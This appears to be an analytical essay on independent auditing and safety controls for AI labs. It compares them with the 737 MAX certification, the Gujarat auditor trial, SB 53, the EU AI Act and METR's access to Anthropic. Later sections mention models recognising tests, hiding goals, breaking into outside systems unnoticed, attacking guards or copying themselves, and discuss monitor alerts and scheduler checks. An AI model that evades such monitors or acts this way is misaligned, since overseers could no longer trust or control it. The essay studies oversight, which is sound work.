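Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

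The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. It had the legal power to examine the design and refuse a certificate, which would have cost Boeing a fortune, but it delegated most of the checking to Boeing. From 2009, Boeing picked the engineers who approved work on the FAA's behalf, and it also paid and managed them. By November 2016 the FAA had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, according to a 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that, in a 2016 company survey of these engineers, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

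The FAA also did not get accurate information from Boeing. MCAS was originally designed to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it had given the FAA still contained the old figure, as Dominic Gates reported in the *Seattle Times* in 2019. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need.

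A government advisory committee concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system of delegating checks was effective, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Crashes also became much rarer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work, though that decline had many causes. The case against delegation is stronger for the newest and most dangerous features. Congress took roughly this view in December 2020, when it limited the delegation of novel safety-critical features and required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who do the delegated work.

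AI labs also know far more about their products than any government does, so a regulator will have to rely on them for some of the evidence. But the 737 MAX case suggests that the labs should not choose and manage the people who judge that evidence.

### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence than any single accident, because researchers changed the auditors' incentives at some plants and not at others. Every year, each industrial plant likely to pollute heavily had to choose and pay an approved auditor to measure its emissions and report to the state regulator.

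Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements.
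3. A separate team went back and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors partly by how accurate the repeat measurements showed them to be.

The old system had been producing very little information. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. If $v$ is the true share of violators and $r$ the reported share, and every reported violation is real, the chance that a plant with a clean report is breaking the limit is

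$$\frac{v - r}{1 - r} = \frac{0.59 - 0.07}{1 - 0.07} \approx 0.56.$$

Somebody who knew nothing about a plant would have put the chance at 59%, so a clean audit hardly changed the odds.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. If the reduction was the same for particulates, the chance of a violation despite a clean report would have fallen from 56% to about 20%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of competence was not the main problem.

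The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. If emissions count as harm, the reform passes all three tests of a successful transfer, and the trial had a proper comparison group. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

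In a second experiment with the regulator, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same team doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been using its own judgement to visit many of the worst offenders, and the extra random visits found fewer extreme violations. Inspecting more often achieved much less than giving auditors a reason to report truthfully.

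Repeat measurements are probably the easiest part to copy in AI. An outside team could rerun a random fifth of the safety tests a lab reports. If the lab had falsified ten results, the team would have a $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$ chance of catching at least one, provided it could reproduce the tests. Randomly assigning auditors to labs would be harder because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Gujarat's auditors could also compare their readings with a fixed limit, whereas there is no agreed limit for how likely a model can be to deceive its developers.

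### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it mainly requires developers to disclose how they govern their models and reduce risk, explain how they assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over $10^{26}$ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

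The law does not require an independent audit. An earlier version would have required one every year, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. Under the final text, a large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and how much they took part in assessing a model, so a developer that used them very little could comply by disclosing that. The state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but it has no routine right under the law to inspect a lab.

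The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest duties and 0.005% for a lab with $20 billion in revenue. The Attorney General does not appear to have collected any penalties under the law so far. A lab probably has more to fear from publicity, or from a lawsuit under older laws like the one California filed against OpenAI in November.

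Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, describe the approach of California's SB 53 as "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. The report is mainly a guide to implementing the law and does not measure whether labs have become safer since the law passed. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and say that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They also note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

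The list of contributors also shows how few people can do this work. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports. A member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't suggest that the contributors wrote anything dishonest, but it will be hard to keep checkers separate from the companies they check when both recruit from the same small group.

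### The European rules

The EU's AI Act goes much further than SB 53. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

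The Commission can demand documents, ask for access to source code, and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have fined a frontier lab or withdrawn a model, so the labs don't yet know how strict it will be.

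Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the Code of Practice. Most leading labs have signed it, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a signatory that searched early, for instance through a public call, and found nobody qualified. The labs pick the evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did.

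In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that external experts inform its decisions to accept a risk "as available and appropriate". It is more concrete about information security, where it aligns its programme with several international standards and obtains SOC 2 evaluations, a type of audit that many software companies buy. Auditors can assess security because they have agreed criteria for it, but they have no comparable criteria for whether a model has harmful goals.

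The Commission pays for some outside expertise. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office develop methods for assessing loss of control. METR also evaluates the labs, so the AI Office and the labs both rely on the same staff of a few dozen people.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies and a White House task force agreed on the first deadlines. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding.

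According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

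Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. The company also writes those standards and chooses and pays the auditor. The published commitments don't specify what the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. Such an audit could be excellent if the company wanted it to be, but it could also resemble Gujarat's old system, in which auditors reported what their clients wanted.

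The deadline may still help by making it easy to notice when a company refuses to hire an auditor. It could also create enough demand for new auditing firms to form. But if six large companies try to hire from a tiny field within a few weeks, some will probably end up with general consultants who have never tested a frontier model.

### METR inside Anthropic

The arrangement closest to a working outside check began as a voluntary offer from a lab. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues who work on risk.

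METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic gave up the right to veto them, as Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

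The earlier terms were much weaker. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the METR reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Even such a limited review could have an effect. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its February risk report about the danger of its models automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

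METR's largest published study of Anthropic so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much faster the company was improving its models than before. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

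The access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal writing. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it was less certain and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's view that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference is small, but outsiders could not have found it without the private report.

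Readers can't check much of the rest. This study began in August under broader terms than the October arrangement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. It could also decline individual requests, and Brinsa notes that METR neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models. The study took about 28 person-weeks, while a nuclear industry team of 20 spends about 40 person-weeks on each routine visit to a single power plant.

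*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its staff have too many friends at the labs, and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw from the audit.

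METR is more financially independent than most auditors in any industry. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, although its About page discloses that it uses large amounts of free computing from the labs. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't make its examiners leave, and their regulator can restrict its business. METR could publish a warning if it found something alarming, but it couldn't make Anthropic stop.

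The lack of settled methods may be harder to fix than either of those problems. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, worries in a personal essay that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could check, and no one has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards. Anthropic withheld much of that evidence from them through its redactions in November.

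### Proposals for stronger audits

Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels in January 2026 to clarify how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the second, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Boeing's regulators would have needed an audit close to that level to learn what its pilots were hiding. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

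Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly meets the second level, since METR sees much private information. But METR's November study covered one question, and a full audit would also cover security, misuse and how the company makes safety decisions.

Several other recommendations would protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between a lab and an auditor would have to wait before working on related audits. A body modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms would oversee the auditors and have the power to revoke their accreditation. Each finding would expire when the facts behind it changed, which matters because a lab may alter a model within days of an audit.

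Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor need urgent study. Gujarat's central pool is an obvious candidate. Labs could pay a fixed levy to a public body, which would choose and pay their auditors. Some contributors to the Brundage proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, which is a reason to put a public body in charge of standards.

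The table scores each arrangement on the four parts. The scores for the accord reflect what the companies have published so far.

| Arrangement | Access | Competence | Independence from the payer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX certification | Partial: full legal powers, but out-of-date information | Partial | Weak: Boeing paid and managed most checkers | Strong on paper |
| Gujarat before the trial | Good | Good | None | Weak, since reports hid violations |
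| Gujarat during the trial | Good | Good | Strong | Strong for the dirtiest plants |
| SB 53 | Weak: reports and summaries | Growing | Strong for the state, but the evidence comes from labs | Weak: up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Strong on paper | Partial, with outside help | Strong for the Commission, weaker for evaluators that labs choose | Strong on paper, largely untested |
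| White House accord | Undefined | Undefined | Weak: labs choose and pay | None beyond publicity |
| METR at Anthropic | Strong, but Anthropic can withdraw it | Skilled but small, without settled methods | Strong on money, weaker on social ties | Publicity only |
| Second assurance level, as proposed | Strong | Depends on accreditation | Better, with payment unresolved | Depends on who requires the audit |

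None of the current arrangements for AI scores well on all four. The European Commission can punish a lab but has yet to show that it will, while METR has access to a lab but no power over it. They could complement each other if the Commission appointed people with METR's skills and used its legal powers to get them access.

### Can compulsion drive out ownership?

A legal duty can weaken the sense of professional responsibility that leads people to correct one another. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of them began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections there roughly doubled, and stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine let them treat the extra time as a service they could buy.

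The fine was only about $3, and a large enough one would presumably have worked. But California's maximum penalty is also small for the companies that would pay it. A researcher who now reports near misses because colleagues expect it might leave the matter to the lawyers once any report could lead to a penalty. Some staff in England's top-down infection programme similarly resorted to ticking boxes.

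Nuclear power and anaesthesia, two of the most successful fields, show that compulsion and ownership can coexist. They don't show that compulsion usually preserves ownership, because people picked them as examples after they had succeeded. Anaesthesia is also the weaker comparison, because the pressure there came from insurers, courts and employers more than from any regulator.

In both fields, people who knew the work wrote much of the detailed standard, and someone else imposed consequences for ignoring it. Gujarat's reform divided responsibility in a similar way. The new rules made it much harder to lie about the plants' emissions but left the plants to decide how to run their boilers. A law that required labs to give auditors access and report truthfully would probably do little harm to engineers' professional pride, since few of them take pride in hiding test results.

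Prescribing particular safety tests would be riskier. *Unsafe at any AUC* counts model-focused auditing and documentation among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" of AI safety. That judgement is too sweeping for repeat measurements, which worked in Gujarat, but it does apply to any test that a model can recognise. If a law required such a test, labs would have to keep running it even after their own researchers stopped trusting the results.

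## Whether lessons from older industries apply to AI

The histories of anaesthesia, infection control, nuclear power and other fields suggest a forecast for AI. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Borrowed practices that kept working had most of the six conditions, and those that decayed into paperwork lacked several.
2. The conditions caused the difference.
3. AI development resembles the older fields in the respects that matter.
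4. AI labs lack several of the conditions.

Therefore, many of the practices that labs have borrowed will also decay.

Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the argument. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 41% ($0.8^4$). The forecast could still come true for other reasons.

### What a handful of cases can show

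The first premise has exceptions even among the cases that suggested it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside checks or penalties for its first decade, yet Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it greatly reduced accidents. Infections in English intensive care were already falling before the national programme began, at a time of government pressure that many staff resented. Operators at Peach Bottom slept on duty during years of peer inspections and poor ratings. Because the premise is qualified by "most", a few exceptions don't disprove it, but each one makes it less useful for prediction.

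A more serious problem is that people choose these cases for their known outcomes. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs, draws its lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl, Challenger and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. It identifies warning signs such as constant rush and a dislike of bad news, and says they are widespread in the technology industry. If so, the signs may be poor predictors. Suppose 90% of the companies that had a disaster were always in a rush, but so were 80% of those that never had one. Knowing that a company is always in a rush would then raise the odds of a disaster by only an eighth. A researcher who studies only disasters would miss this, because the companies that never had one are left out.

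Hindsight also affects how people score the cases. Suppose an analyst has eight cases and considers 50 factors, none of which matters. If each factor has a 50% chance of being present in each case, it has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight outcomes, and the chance that at least one of the 50 matches is 18%. Now suppose two of the cases are ambiguous, and the analyst reads them in whichever way suits the theory. A factor then has to match only the other six, and the chance of at least one spurious match rises to 54%. The six conditions are more plausible than factors picked at random, but an analyst may still be tempted to read ambiguous cases in their favor.

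The second premise is harder to test because the conditions tend to occur together. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, but older industries provide perhaps a dozen well-documented cases. After Three Mile Island, American utilities got peer inspectors and a stricter regulator at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. The accident may also have frightened operators into taking more care. Causation may also run the other way, since people are more likely to adopt a practice as their own standard once they have seen it work.

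The second premise has experimental support as well as famous stories. In Gujarat, researchers changed the auditors' incentives at randomly chosen plants, and those plants then polluted less. This is good causal evidence for one condition, outside enforcement, in cases where the inspector can measure the harm directly. The evidence for professional ownership is weaker, although researchers watched nurses and doctors correct one another and saw how it changed the work. The evidence that an insurer or another paying party makes the difference is weaker still. The six conditions therefore don't deserve equal weight in a forecast about AI.

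### Is AI a new kind of hazard?

Kroll and colleagues make the best case for the third premise. They argue that real AI systems "are not so novel nor resistant to assessment", because the organisations that build and run them fail in familiar ways. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would badly hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later. A lab could respond to an unwelcome safety test in the same way, whatever kind of model it was testing.

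*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, an older academic note, points out that a human organisation deploys every AI system, and argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. The term comes from studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, which run complex and dangerous operations with few accidents. Feakins and colleagues note that in some uses frontier AI meets a standard definition of a safety-critical system, since its failure could kill people or destroy property.

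Kroll and colleagues also give an example from within the software industry. Large internet companies use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep complicated, constantly changing services running. Its main tool is the error budget, the amount of failure a company agrees in advance to tolerate. If a service has to work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used those minutes, the engineers can hold back new features until it is reliable again. Leaders can often overrule them, but the discipline deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

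The example is good evidence that software companies can sustain a safety practice that slows them down. But a service failure is visible within minutes and drives customers away, so the practice already meets two of the six conditions. Kroll and colleagues say that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside.

They also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, and think that worry about hypothetical future systems distracts from harm in real settings. But labs wrote their safety frameworks partly to deal with those systems. The claim that AI is not so new is therefore convincing for an event like the Hugging Face break-in, where models got through ordinary computer security. It gives much less reason to think that older methods can deal with a model that hides its goals.

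Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* that the difference is fundamental. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor for a spacecraft that would fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it against heat and radiation beforehand, but on the mission it had to work the first time. This was possible because they knew exactly what the sensor should do, such as deliver a measurement at fixed intervals within a stated margin of error. They also understood the device well enough to predict its test results, so a surprising result meant they had missed something.

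Nobody can specify in advance what an AI should do to found and run a company. Byrnes gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who in 1994 could not have had instructions for running a modern cloud computing business because no such business existed. An AI would be valuable in that job because its owner couldn't write those instructions.

Several commenters on the essay thought Byrnes was asking for too much. They argued that engineers don't need to specify everything a system should do if they can specify what must never happen. If lightning would destroy a machine, for example, its designers have to keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. An established method called STPA works this way. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, map who or what controls each part of the system, and look for commands that could lead to a loss by being wrong, missing or late. A stop order that reaches a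 training run two hours late counts as a hazard even if every component is working. It isn't clear that labs have exhausted this approach. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that labs' frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards.

Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to guarantee even a prohibition such as "don't break the law". A car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm indoor track may fail completely in cold rain, and an AI will eventually have to work in conditions that nobody could safely test. This reply is strong for rules about a model's judgement, but weaker for a rule such as "this training environment has no connection to the internet", which engineers can state exactly and check.

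AI models' ability to recognise a test has a precedent in the car industry. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions in ordinary traffic, much as a lab can monitor a model in real use. But the cars followed a rule that engineers had written, whereas a model may learn to recognise signs of a test that its developers don't know about, and its successor may learn different ones a few months later.

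So the third premise is largely true of the organisations and of containment, and doubtful for hazards that depend on what a model wants.

### Practices that don't fit

If the third premise is false, the forecast may get worse. On a more pessimistic view, most practices from aviation and medicine won't transfer to AI research at all, because they come from work that people understand well enough to write useful checklists for. If labs adopt expensive practices that don't fit, staff will follow them without thinking and get used to ignoring warnings. The exceptions, on this view, are a few habits that require little knowledge of the technology, such as reporting mistakes without fear and letting junior aircrew correct the captain.

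Some evidence from biology supports this. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* (Raemon, 2023) discusses what AI companies could learn from safety in other fields. Biologists told Raemon that some laboratory rules were too strict, such as washing your hands for 15 minutes after a spill, and that staff thought the rules existed to protect the institution from blame. In a comment on the essay, a reader describes a high-containment laboratory where the reader's wife had worked on dangerous viruses. Everyone had trained for about a month and passed an exam, but people still put off replacing the filters and batteries in their protective suits and worked through the night without sleep. The reader thought they did this because nothing bad had happened so far.

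This account is second-hand and concerns one laboratory, but it is a useful warning about relying on training, since the people there knew the danger well. As a remedy, Raemon thinks a lab should separate the rules that matter from those that exist to avoid blame, so that staff don't learn to ignore both.

Some people think AI companies had already begun to treat warning signs as normal. In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model will read. Rehberger argued that companies were relying on model outputs that can be wrong or hostile. Willison had long worried that nobody would care until an attack caused serious financial damage. The events of 2026 only partly support the view that companies had grown used to warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their own work after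 that summer's break-ins, but Anthropic's models had been breaking into outside systems since January without anyone at the company noticing.

### Arrangements that are a few months old

The fourth premise may go out of date. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by mid-August the company had paused some training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in September, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Anyone who judged the company on its practices in May would have missed most of these changes. The accord with the White House, the planned standards body and METR's access to Anthropic are also only a few months old.

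The labs are changing fast, which is a good reason to distrust any fixed verdict on them but a weaker reason to expect safety practices to last. NASA introduced independent technical warrants after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and a new administrator had replaced them by 2006. Habits can also take much longer to change than documents. Genesis Health System, which runs hospitals in Iowa, reported cutting serious safety events to zero only after nine years of training, investigation and regular safety meetings, and the hospitals judged for themselves which events counted.

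It is also too early to tell whether the new arrangements will decay. Suppose a durable practice has a 15% chance each year of turning into ritual and a fragile one has a 50% chance. The durable practice would have a 92% chance of surviving its first six months, and the fragile one would have a 71% chance. A practice that still works after six months would therefore have only about 30% higher odds of being durable than it had at the start.

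Together, the four premises give reason to expect trouble where a borrowed practice lacks the better-supported conditions, so a lab should have to explain why its own version will last. They don't justify a confident forecast that most borrowed practices will decay.

### Checks that software runs on every job

In one respect, safety practices are easier to transfer to AI development than to a hospital, because software can automatically check that a safeguard is in place and block a job from starting if it isn't. Ontario's surgical teams, by contrast, could record a checklist as completed when they had only ticked the boxes.

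The idea is older than computers. Kroll and colleagues quote a principle from 1915 for designing factory machines: if a worker has to do something for safety, the machine shouldn't run until the worker has done it. The connectors on an anaesthesia machine work on similar lines. In a lab, the natural place for such a guard is the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to computers. Before starting a training run, it could check three things:

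- The environment has no route to the internet.
- A monitor is reading what the model does.
- The records go to storage that neither the model nor the staff can alter.

A scheduler can check each job for the required safeguards and block the run if any check fails. Suppose a lab runs 200,000 jobs a year and its engineers, working from a checklist, forget a safeguard in 1% of them. Then 2,000 jobs run without full protection. A scheduler could bring that number close to zero because fatigue and deference to senior colleagues don't affect automated checks.

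OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which models above a set level of capability can use tools, according to The Next Web. If the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, as 日本時事新聞 reported in November. The September guidelines also call for staff to keep tamper-proof records of what models do during training, testing and internal use, according to 卜. An auditor could use these records to check whether monitoring was running on a particular day, instead of relying on a form.

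Automating a check can prevent staff from skipping it, but doesn't make the check effective. If a monitor reads everything and detects only half of the dangerous behaviour, the lab will miss the other half even though it complies fully with its policy.

Someone also has to act on the alerts. The Next Web describes how OpenAI's system works. Monitors read a model's step-by-step reasoning and its internal state, pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, and that investigator can page staff. The arithmetic of rare events makes this difficult. Let $N$ be the number of runs, $d$ the number that are truly dangerous, $s$ the share of dangerous runs the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of harmless runs it flags by mistake. The fraction of alerts that are real is

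$$\frac{sd}{sd + f(N-d)}.$$

Suppose a lab has a million runs a week, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one harmless run in a thousand. The monitor will produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% are real. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take eight or nine people working full-time. An automated investigator that dismissed 95% of the false alerts would leave about 50 of them, which people could review properly. But if it also dismissed one real alert in ten, the lab would miss about one of the nine.

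Kroll and colleagues point out that humans are generally ineffective as a backup to automation, because their attention fades when the machine does almost everything. In 2018 an Uber test car with automated driving killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver wasn't watching the road. A lab can depend less on attention by making a job stop after an alert unless somebody actively clears the alert. OpenAI's guidelines include a rule of this kind. But each false alarm then wastes computing time, so the research teams will want a less sensitive monitor, and the commercial pressure moves from the person who checks alerts to the person who sets the monitor's threshold.

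So it matters who can change the settings. An engineer who can't skip a check may still be able to add an exception for an urgent project. The lab can require a second signature for exceptions and show the full list to an auditor, but somebody still has to refuse the bad ones. Unlike the worker at a factory machine in 1915, the model may also be able to attack the guard itself. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested focusing on something much simpler than the model, such as an isolated switch that cuts a data centre's power. Engineers know how to make a switch very reliable, but it won't help if nobody decides to press it or if the model has already copied itself elsewhere.

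Other decisions can't be reduced to a check. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, lists some that employees made around the Hugging Face break-in: how to test a model whose abilities they didn't know, whether and how to supervise it, and how soon to resume work after a partial repair. Software can enforce such decisions once people have made them.

A lab can at least test whether its staff respond to alerts. Internet companies sometimes cause failures in their own live systems to see how well the systems and staff recover, a practice called chaos engineering. A lab could send a realistic false escape through the whole chain unannounced and measure how long someone takes to stop the job. Monthly tests would soon give it a record of how staff respond without public or press attention.

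The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines is a harder case. A scheduler could easily block a training run until somebody uploaded one. But Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or colleagues saw it as a formality, and the scheduler's check wouldn't show whether the report's writer was really trying to stop the run.
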